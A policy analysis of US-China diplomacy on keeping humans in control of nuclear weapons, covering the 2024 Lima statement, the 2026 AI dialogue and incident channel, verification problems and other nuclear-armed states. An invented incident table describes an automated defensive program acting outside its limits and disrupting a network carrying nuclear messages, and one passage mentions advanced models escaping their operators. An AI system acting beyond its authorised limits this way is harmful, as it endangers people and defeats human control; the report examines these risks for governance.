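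In April 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to hold the two countries' first official talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The talks were harder because one side had sent technical experts and the other political officials. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

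The Geneva meeting probably contributed little to the wording agreed in Lima. According to Sullivan, the nuclear sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so officials must have started on it before the meeting. But the meeting established AI as a subject the two governments could discuss while their nuclear talks were frozen. That may have allowed China to accept a sentence about nuclear weapons without appearing to return to arms control.

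### The Lima sentence

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's official summary of their talks, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

The word "maintain" implies that both countries already had human control, so neither had to change anything or explain how its system worked at the time. The word does rule out a later move to automated launch, but a government that had already automated more than its rival suspected could accept the sentence just as easily.

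The phrase "human control" doesn't specify which human must make the decision to launch, or when. A leader could delegate launch authority to a commander in the field, and a human would still be making the decision. A harder case is a system that a leader switches on during a crisis and that will launch by itself if the capital is destroyed. Most people would call this a breach of the promise, since nobody decides at the moment of launch. But a government that wanted such a system could argue that a human made the decision in advance, and the wording doesn't clearly rule out that interpretation.

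The phrase "the decision to use" is the narrowest part of the sentence, because it leaves out warning and decision support beforehand and carrying out the order afterwards. The sentence also covers only a country's own nuclear weapons, so it would not prevent either side from using AI to attack the other's command systems with conventional missiles or through a computer network. Such an attack could make the victim fear that it would soon be unable to retaliate, and push it towards using nuclear weapons while it still could.

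The sentence does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", although the sentences before and after it do. This is an advantage because the sentence covers any machine, including the older automation in existing command systems, and the two governments can apply it without first agreeing on what counts as AI.

In the next sentence, which is broader but less demanding, the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". This would cover warning and decision-support software, as well as AI used in cyberattacks. Because each government can decide for itself what is prudent, a negotiator could use the sentence to raise these subjects but not to complain about a violation.

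Neither sentence is legally binding. States can make binding agreements in many forms, but they must intend to create legal obligations, and "affirmed the need" only records a shared opinion. The leaders signed no treaty and provided no way to check compliance. A later president could abandon the commitment without formally withdrawing from it. The commitment is political, protected mainly by the embarrassment either government would suffer for openly breaking it.

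### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start an official dialogue. Most of the published results concerned commerce. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* describes plans for two new bilateral institutions, and Ng's (2026) *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists trade and investment mechanisms among the results of the year's summits.

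The AI talks continued alongside the trade talks. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices and proposed the AI incident alerts. The Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) calls them a "notification mechanism". Lonergan reports that Bessent said the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

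Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the White House, he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The two governments published separate accounts of the outcome. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese accounts include a government summary and a short Xinhua announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The table compares what the two governments published about AI, using Lonergan's quotations from both and the Xinhua announcement.

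| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Human control | No equivalent line in the quoted passages | AI must remain under human control |
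| Nuclear weapons | Not in the quoted passages | Not in the quoted passages or the announcement |

The two governments described the same practical arrangements. Both also referred to the "next" meeting even though they were announcing a new dialogue, which suggests that they counted their September discussions as the first.

The difference in names could matter for nuclear talks. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while many people take it to mean only the most powerful future systems. A program that merges radar and satellite data is not superintelligent by any ordinary standard. If one government proposed discussing such software in an "SI" dialogue, the other could reply that it was outside the agreed subject. The Lima sentence avoids this problem.

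Lonergan thinks China's 2026 line about human control echoes the Lima statement. The wording is similar, but the Lima statement is about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the 2026 line is about AI as a whole and mentions no specific decision. If Chinese officials use "human control" as broadly as their experts' glossary does, they may be thinking mainly of advanced models that escape their operators. American negotiators should not assume that the broader line renews the nuclear promise. The simplest way to find out is to ask China to repeat the original wording.

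At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This work may prove more relevant to nuclear weapons than the AI dialogue, because it would normally involve defence officials, who are better placed than trade negotiators to discuss a false warning.

### What happened in November

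On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these topics. By 17 November neither government had announced a date for a separate session.

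There is still no public sign that the promised exchange took place. Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the governments may regard this as the exchange, but they have not published an agenda, an agreed text or a list of AI specialists who attended.

Bessent is the only source for the most specific result. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both statements.

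The first version would apply to every military decision made with AI, including an automatic response to a cyberattack. The second would exempt anything that a government did not consider major. Both would cover a nuclear launch, which is obviously major, so both are broader than the Lima sentence. But they require less, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Neither clearly covers the assessment of a warning, since a government could say that reporting an attack is neither a decision nor an action.

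China has described the result differently. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi on the safety risks of AI and on keeping it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. According to Reuters, Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good. He rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that nine days later neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

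Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately. Chinese official summaries often leave out what the other side considers important, and Xi would have had little reason to object. But until China confirms the understanding, it is weaker than the Lima sentence, which negotiators had worked out in advance.

Nuclear weapons did come up in Shenzhen, but in the three-way meeting with Putin. The dialogue on nuclear risks promised there has no venue or agenda, as Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, and the promise does not mention AI. The United States and China therefore now have separate dialogues planned on AI and on nuclear weapons, with neither set to cover both subjects. Software used in nuclear warning might not be discussed in either, since officials in each could reasonably assume that it belonged to the other.

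### The people at the table

Under Biden, the National Security Council and the State Department ran the AI talks. In 2026 the Treasury has led them, largely because it already had a working channel to Beijing. When the two countries negotiated over tariffs in May 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* named Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as the American negotiators and He Lifeng as the Chinese one. AI was later added to these existing talks.

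This arrangement helps because Bessent and He meet often and have access to their presidents. They got an incident channel approved within a week of discussing it in New York, while nuclear diplomats had struggled even to arrange a meeting. An arms control official with more expertise but less access might not have managed this.

But neither the Treasury nor He's office commands nuclear forces or runs a warning system. A serious discussion of warning software would need the Pentagon, STRATCOM and State Department arms control specialists on the American side, and the armed forces on the Chinese side. A treasury secretary can repeat that humans must be involved in military decisions, but would have to consult other departments before saying what an officer at a warning centre must check.

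China's Foreign Ministry, which handles both AI and nuclear weapons in its arms control department, could in principle connect the subjects more easily. But its diplomats might repeat China's existing positions on arms control. They could answer an American proposal about warning software by saying, as China has before, that its arsenal is too small for such talks, or by demanding a no-first-use treaty. They are also not the Treasury's usual counterparts, so a nuclear proposal that Bessent made to He Lifeng might have to pass through another ministry before anyone could answer it.

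Nuclear questions are unlikely to reach the agenda unless the presidents put them there. The best arrangement would probably be a small group on nuclear command within the AI dialogue, made up of military and arms control officials from both countries. Bessent and He could stay in charge and use their access to the presidents to settle disputes. The group could start with the Lima sentence, which China has already accepted, and discuss only what each government thinks it covers.

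Adding nuclear weapons to the talks could slow work on civilian AI risks, where agreement looks easier. Chinese officials might also suspect that the Americans were using AI to draw them into arms control. These objections count against a broad nuclear agenda, but they are less persuasive against discussing a sentence both countries have already endorsed, particularly if the group leaves out the size of either arsenal.

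### Chips and Taiwan

The United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, partly to slow Chinese progress in military AI. Beijing sees these controls as contradicting American appeals for cooperation. At Lima, Xi spent much of his opening remarks on technology and criticised "small yard, high fences", a reference to the controls. Biden made no concession, and NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that his team was urging the incoming Trump administration to keep the controls. Despite this dispute, the two leaders announced their statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

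Something similar happened in 2026. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xi still met Trump and called for more cooperation on AI safety. Bessent said afterwards that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI.

These two cases suggest that China will accept a general promise despite the controls. They are weaker evidence about detailed talks, which need months of cooperation from officials whom either government can withdraw at any time. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip restrictions could test how far relations have improved. The trade truce also expires on 10 January 2027. Because the same officials handle tariffs and AI, a breakdown in talks on one could easily interrupt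 talks on the other.

China might ask for looser chip controls in return for a more specific nuclear commitment, but this trade would be bad for both countries. Each benefits if the other keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons, even if it gets nothing else in return. If China traded this safeguard for chips, it would also imply that it might withdraw the safeguard if the chips stopped coming. Some American officials might still be tempted, since Washington has few other things that Beijing wants.

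Taiwan is probably the greater danger to the talks. In Beijing in May, Xi warned that mishandling the issue could provoke "an extremely dangerous situation", according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The Communist Party's newspaper had just called Taiwan "the first red line" in relations with the United States (Fortune, 2026). The White House left Taiwan out of its account of that visit. Xi raised the issue again in Shenzhen, and Xinhua quotes Trump as saying the United States does not support independence for the island.

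The two disputes also overlap, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A crisis there would threaten American AI companies' chip supply, and it is the most likely way for the United States and China to come close to nuclear war. Clear rules about warning software would be most valuable in such a crisis, but the precedent of July 2024 suggests that an American arms sale could stop the talks long before officials finish writing them.

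The Lima text shows that the governments can agree on human control over nuclear weapons while disagreeing about Taiwan, since it also includes Biden's objections to Chinese military activity around the island. Negotiators could take advantage of this by recording each small agreement as they reach it, because a sentence that both presidents have announced can survive a suspension of talks better than an unfinished draft.

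### Was the promise cheap?

Critics can make a good case that the United States and China gave up nothing in the Lima commitment, since no one has shown that either country planned to delegate the launch decision to AI. The commitment did not require a change to any weapon or procedure, and it left out warning and decision support, where militaries actually want to use AI. If both governments would have behaved the same way without the commitment, it did not make anyone safer.

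Supporters answer that the commitment mattered because of who made it. Sullivan called it an important first step towards managing a long-term risk. China had never made such a statement before, had suspended arms control talks only four months earlier, and had to depart from Russia's position to agree. The commitment also took more than a year to negotiate, which suggests that it required some concessions.

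The long negotiation is good evidence that China found the statement diplomatically awkward, but it does not show that China gave up any military option. Governments can spend months on harmless wording when they distrust the other side's motives. The promise may also have had a small military drawback, since a leader who has endorsed human control would find it harder to make the kind of automated threat tested in the British surveys. But this matters little for China because it has a no-first-use policy.

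Later events favour the critics. A promise meant to open a subject should lead to further discussion, but after two years there is little sign of any. Neither the AI passages from September 2026 nor China's account of the Shenzhen meeting repeats the nuclear sentence. The change of government in Washington explains some of the delay, since Trump's officials had to build their own relationship with Beijing and chose to begin with trade. It does not explain why, once they had an AI dialogue, they left out the one nuclear point China had already agreed to.

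The supporters are still right that Lima helped later negotiators. An American official who wants to discuss warning software no longer has to persuade China that AI and nuclear weapons should be discussed together, because Xi has already accepted this. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Repeating the Lima statement there would require almost as little of the two governments as it did in 2024, though it would commit a second American president. A promise that a person will check any warning of an attack before it reaches the leader would require more, because both militaries would have to examine how their systems work.

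## Setting up an incident channel and checking compliance

In September 2026, the United States and China each announced their incident channel in one sentence. Before a duty officer can use it, the two governments have to agree on who will answer, what to report and how to interpret silence. They have also promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but neither has a way to check whether the other is keeping that promise.

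### What the governments have settled

*U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent described a line through which either government could quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models. Bessent presented the channel as a means of communication, not a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The White House fact sheet on the summit does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

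| Question | Settled in public by mid-November 2026? |
|---|---|
| Who staffs the channel? | No |
| What triggers a message? | Only in outline: a "serious" incident, with no threshold |
| What must a message contain? | No |
| How does the receiver know it is genuine? | No |
| How soon is a reply due? | No, although Bessent expects the first alert to be quick |
| What happens if no reply comes? | No |

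Officials may have agreed on more in private, and they should keep the authentication method secret anyway, but the basic rules still seem unsettled. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Xinhua reports that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which officials could use to set a deadline for these rules.

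Bessent's description also leaves out that the channel has to carry questions as well as warnings. A government whose network fails may want to ask whether its rival's software is responsible.

### Four Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his cables home by Western Union. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, he later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. The 1963 hotline replaced the messenger with a teleprinter link that operators tested every hour. It carried text instead of speech, so each leader could write in his own language and both capitals had a record. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship only to investigate. Soviet forces might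 have seen the aircraft but could not have seen why they were flying there, and an AI incident would raise the same difficulty.

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is the closest precedent for deciding when to send a message. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. They promised the same if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems or their communications, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty to notify depends on the danger, so the sender does not first have to work out whether a person, a program or a broken cable caused it. China is not a party to the agreement.

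The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with collisions and mock attacks between warships. The two navies exchanged reports on incidents through their attachés, and their officers met every year to review them. A yearly review would suit AI because it may take weeks to establish the cause of a software failure. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue that would include such reviews. The proposal, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, is modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in 1998. That agreement is a mixed precedent because China cancelled the maritime meetings in 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

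Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices staffed day and night. The centres mostly exchange routine notices in a fixed format, such as advance word of missile tests, that arms control agreements require. Their staff therefore know the equipment and what a normal message looks like before anything goes wrong.

### Rules for the channel

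The most detailed public design for an incident channel is in another IAPS paper, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh. They would house the channel in civilian agencies because political disputes disrupt military links more easily. The State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and could alert technical staff without first referring the matter to political leaders.

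This arrangement would suit a stolen model or a runaway commercial program, but civilian staff might not recognise the danger of a fault close to nuclear command. The director of the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center is a State Department official and the deputy is a serving military officer. The AI channel needs a similar mix. ABC News reports that the governments also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. They should decide beforehand which channel to use for an incident that falls under both.

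Deciding which events warrant a message is harder. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry association, stresses that a reporting system depends on how it defines reportable events and separates them from minor ones. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A ten-second failure in a nuclear communications network might harm nobody and need no such response, but could still alarm a government that feared an attack. The 1971 test is better for nuclear systems. A government should send a message if the event could make the other side fear an attack, even if nobody has yet shown that AI caused it.

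Elmgren and Koh exclude slow problems, such as software that gradually becomes less accurate, and leave clearly hostile acts by states to other mechanisms. Regular meetings can deal with the slow problems. Excluding hostile acts only works if officials read "clearly" strictly, because messages are most needed when nobody is sure whether an incident was hostile. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that a trigger is useless unless it is clear who has the relevant data at each stage. A foreign ministry cannot report a fault that a company or a military unit has not disclosed.

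The first message should give the time of the event, the kind of system affected, what the sender knows and does not know, what the sender is doing about it and when the next message will come. In a nuclear crisis, it may have to go out within minutes, so civilian reporting rules are a poor guide to its contents. The non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises one set that requires AI developers to report the harm done, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause within 2 to 15 days. IAPS recommends a standard text template. The template should not ask for a technical description of the fault, because this could show a rival where a system is weak.

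Receivers also need to know that a message is genuine, especially now that software can imitate a voice. Dedicated terminals with codes exchanged in advance would help, as would confirmation by a second route, such as an embassy, though neither would prove that the message is true. The line must also keep working when other networks fail. *Call me maybe*, a study of hotlines written for the charitable organisation Founders Pledge, warns that existing lines may not survive the cyber operations or nuclear wars they are meant to control.

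The reply should come in two parts. Duty staff could acknowledge a message within five minutes without asking permission, and a first substantive answer could follow within half an hour. The Defense Telephone Link between the American and Chinese militaries needs 48 hours' notice for a call, so it could not meet either deadline. If no reply comes, the sender should try the second route and keep sending updates. Both governments should agree beforehand that silence is neither an admission nor a denial.

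### An invented incident

In a hypothetical incident, a defensive program belonging to Country A disrupts a military network in Country B while pursuing an intruder. The network also carries messages for B's nuclear forces.

| Minute | What happens | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B loses part of the network. Backup links still work. | None |
| 5 | B's technicians trace the disruption to A but cannot tell who or what started it. | B reports the disruption and asks what A knows. |
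| 8 | A's duty staff know nothing about it. | A acknowledges the question and promises an answer by minute 25. |
| 20 | A's military finds that its program has acted outside its limits, and shuts it down. | None |
| 25 | A's officials approve a standard reply. | A describes an unauthorised automated action, stopped at minute 20, with the cause still under investigation. |
| 35 | B's technicians confirm that the disruption ended at minute 20. Its sensors show no missile launches. | B acknowledges the reply and asks for a report within 12 hours. |

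B has to judge whether the disruption is an accident or the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. A's word alone is weak evidence, because an attacker would also call it an accident. But B can check for itself whether the disruption stopped when A said it did and whether any missiles followed. A also has to find out whether someone else had taken over its program, and whether B is using the question to learn how the program works.

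Without the channel, B would have had no explanation during those 35 minutes. It might have dispersed its mobile missiles as a precaution, and A's satellites might have detected the movement before A's officials knew that their own software had caused it. B would also be wise not to accuse A in public yet, because an accusation would make it harder for A's leaders to admit a mistake. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* recommends using an established technical channel before any public attribution.

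The timeline also shows the limits of the channel. A needed 20 minutes to find out what its program had done, and some missiles would arrive in less time. B could risk waiting only because its backup links worked and it expected its forces to survive an attack. If B planned to launch on warning, the answer might come too late.

The overlap between conventional and nuclear networks is likely to grow. The Pentagon is linking its command systems under a strategy called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

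### Will anyone answer?

China's record is the most serious objection to relying on a channel. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline also went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001.

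Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies blames the structure of the Chinese government. She says junior officers cannot take the initiative with Americans, and nobody wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response. Baptista and Chen quote her as saying this "may take days if not longer". In the invented incident, B would wait for days while A's officials looked for someone with the authority to reply.

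Supporters of the channel reply that routine use builds the habit of answering. Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges when nothing is wrong, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking". Routine use could solve part of the problem Freeman describes, because China's leaders could approve a standard acknowledgement once, in advance, and staff could then send it routinely without asking permission each time.

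But Chinese officials may also refuse calls deliberately. In 2023 China's defence ministry said that the United States, by shooting down the balloon, had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks. Regular practice can help when approval is slow, but it would do little to change a refusal made in political anger. China cancelled the maritime meetings in 2022 even though they were routine.

Unlike a telephone, a text channel lets the sender deliver the facts even if nobody replies. If American software caused the accident, Washington could explain it, and Chinese officials could read the explanation while their leaders were still deciding what to say. An accident caused by Chinese software would be worse, because Washington would have to wait for an explanation that only Beijing could give. *Call me maybe* finds the effectiveness of hotlines highly uncertain, but argues that a line that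 might limit a nuclear war is worth having even if it has little chance of working. That argument justifies paying for the channel, but not taking risks on the assumption that the other side will answer.

### Why inspectors cannot check the software

A working channel would help with accidents, but it would not show whether either government was keeping its promise of human control. Lonergan notes that the new arrangements have no means of verification. Arms control inspectors have usually relied on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

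No comparable instrument exists for software. Two identical computers can run different programs, and a technician can change a program minutes after an inspector leaves. An inspector would also need to see the code and how it connects to the rest of the command system, which is knowledge an attacker would want. Even full access might not be enough, because researchers cannot yet explain the inner workings of AI models in a way that all experts accept. Human control also depends on what people do, and reading every line of code would not tell an inspector whether the officer on duty examined the radar data or simply pressed a button.

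The political obstacles are at least as great as the technical ones. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who rejects "a globalist scheme of control" over AI. Kratsios was objecting to global governance, not a bilateral deal, but an administration with this outlook is unlikely to invite Chinese inspectors into a warning centre. China has been even more secretive about its forces than the United States.

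### Substitutes for inspection

Governments have six weaker ways to show that people are still in charge.

| Substitute | What it could reveal | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | Which decisions a government reserves for people, and any later change of wording | Whether crews follow it |
| National law | Who is responsible, and what the legislature forbids | Secret interpretations and breaches |
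| Reports on AI use | The general tasks software performs and the safeguards around it | Uses that the government left out |
| Shared test methods | Whether both countries look for the same faults | Results from real systems, or whether anyone ran the tests |
| Independent national audits | To the government itself, whether its safeguards work | To a rival, the findings or how independent the auditors were |
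| Exercises | How long officials take to answer, and whom they consult | How they would behave if they feared a real attack |

Doctrine and law are the easiest to publish. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This statement of policy carries no penalty, but officials who ignored it would have to answer to committees that control their budgets. Americans would learn less from a similar Chinese law, because China's legislature does not question the armed forces in the same way.

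In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes going beyond declarations by requiring military officials to report regularly on AI tools in nuclear operations and on what they have done to reduce the risks. Independent audits would check that they follow good practice. Reports would be most useful if every government answered the same questions, such as whether a person compares the separate sensor readings before an alert reaches the leader. If a government skipped that question every year, its rival could also learn something from the omission. But a dishonest report could be worse than none, because it might persuade the other side to stop investigating.

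Early progress is most likely on shared test methods, because Bessent already expects the AI dialogue to cover them. Those tests are for commercial models, but engineers in each country could use some of the same methods on their own military systems.

Exercises are unusual because the rival can observe part of the result directly. If Washington sends an unannounced test message at three in the morning, it can measure how quickly Beijing acknowledges it without relying on a Chinese report. It cannot, however, learn anything about the software in China's warning system from a fast reply.

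The six weak checks do not add up to a strong one, because five of them depend largely on what a government chooses to disclose about itself. Those five can all be wrong for the same reason, just as two warning systems can when they share faulty software. Intelligence agencies could compare the documents with what they learn elsewhere, and contradictions might appear over several years, but the agencies would still have trouble catching a government that kept its story consistent.

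The damage from undetected cheating depends on the kind of cheating. A government that automated its launch decision to make its threats more believable would have to tell its rivals, or the threat would not work. It is more likely that officers would approve the software's warnings faster each year until they no longer really check them. A rival would almost certainly not see this, and the government itself might not notice. National audits, including the fail-safe reviews that American and Chinese experts have discussed, are therefore the most valuable of the six, even though they give a rival little proof. An auditor with the right clearance could time the officers and plant a false alarm to see who questions it.

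## Bringing in Russia, other nuclear-armed states and the United Nations

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out Russia and six other nuclear-armed states. Two of these, India and Pakistan, share a border, so a missile from one could reach the other before its government had time for the checks that American and Chinese experts discuss.

### Where the nine states stand

France, the United Kingdom and the United States have made the widest public pledge. On 29 July 2022 they submitted a working paper on "principles and responsible practices" for nuclear-weapon states to that year's NPT review conference. In it, they promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use.

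The United States then tried to get other countries to adopt the wording. In February 2023 it published a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which contained almost the same nuclear sentence. The final version, which other governments could endorse from November, left that sentence out. More than 50 states have joined, most of which have no nuclear weapons. The declaration still matters indirectly for nuclear weapons, because its measures include testing military AI, training users to resist automation bias and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

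In October 2025, Su and colleagues found that national positions were still only partly clear. Statements and votes at the United Nations have since clarified some of them. The last column of the table shows how each state voted in December 2025 on a General Assembly resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems.

| State | Public position on human control | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The 2022 pledge, and the Lima statement with China | Against |
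| France, United Kingdom | The 2022 pledge | Against |
| China | The Lima statement | Abstained |
| Russia | No pledge about AI, but its doctrine reserves the decision for the president | Against |
| India | Humans would decide on nuclear use | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 text that includes human control and involvement | Abstained |
| Israel | None | Against |
| North Korea | None, and a 2022 law provides for "automatic" retaliation | Against |

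India's position is the newest. On 3 November 2025 its delegate told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made transcript. The promise goes about as far as the Lima sentence, but India made it only while explaining an abstention.

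Pakistan has accepted broader language. In September 2024 it joined France, the United Kingdom and the United States in endorsing the Blueprint for Action at a Seoul summit on responsible military AI. The blueprint repeats the 2022 formula of "human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. China did not endorse the blueprint.

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to control them in a particular way. At the November meeting, its delegate explained two other votes but did not mention AI.

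North Korea is the most worrying case. Under its 2022 law on nuclear forces, if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. This could mean that officers would carry out standing orders, with no computer making the decision. Outsiders can't tell whether it does, and North Korea may want its enemies to be unsure.

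### Why Russia holds back

Russia said in 2025 that it was premature for the General Assembly to discuss AI in nuclear command before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). Russia had raised its other objections before then.

In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has argued that the term "meaningful human control" has no general basis in law and only politicises the debate. It wants each state to choose its own methods of control. American and Chinese experts also define "meaningful" differently, so Russia has a point about the word. But that is a reason to negotiate a definition, which Russia has also resisted. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported in November that Moscow was still holding up the talks.

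Russia also objects to separating nuclear risks from other issues. It wants any strategic negotiation to cover missile defences, long-range conventional weapons, the British and French arsenals and NATO's role in Europe. In January 2024 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected an American offer of nuclear talks because of Western support for Ukraine. From Moscow's point of view, a separate deal on AI would give Washington the part of the agenda it wanted without addressing Russia's main complaints.

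Russia may also have a practical reason to avoid the 2022 wording. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to make retaliation possible even if a first strike killed the leadership. Most Western accounts say that officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system existed. A promise of human involvement in "executing" decisions would invite questions about Perimeter. No Russian official has given this as a reason, so this is a guess.

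The narrower Lima sentence should be easier for Moscow to accept, because Russian doctrine already says that the president decides on nuclear use. Su and colleagues also cite Western studies that found Russian experts broadly agree on keeping humans at the centre of the decision. This agreement is poor evidence of what the armed forces will build, but it suggests that the obstacle to Russian acceptance is mainly political.

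Russia is willing to lead on civilian AI. In November 2026, a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The text excluded military uses, and North Korea was among the co-sponsors, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

A few official channels to Moscow remain. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The 1971 accidents agreement has no expiry date, so Washington and Moscow could agree on how to report a software fault under it without a new treaty or a shared definition of AI. Channels for discussing policy are much weaker. Until the three leaders' promised dialogue on nuclear risks begins, the P5 is the main official forum. The best-documented recent channel among experts is a series of P5 roundtables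 that ran from 2022 to 2024.

### India and Pakistan

The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan showed how little time South Asian leaders might have to assess an attack. Su and colleagues report that India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and that one strike targeted an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

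No officer could compare two independent sources in that time. Pakistan therefore has a strong incentive to let software assess warnings, and a rule requiring an officer to check each one might be impossible to follow. Keeping missiles away from the other side's command centres would protect human control here more than any rule about software.

The Rawalpindi case also helps to explain why Pakistan abstained on the UN resolution. Pakistan argued that the resolution missed the risks of AI outside nuclear command systems and ignored differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose. The AI in the case was guiding a conventional missile, which a promise about nuclear command would not cover.

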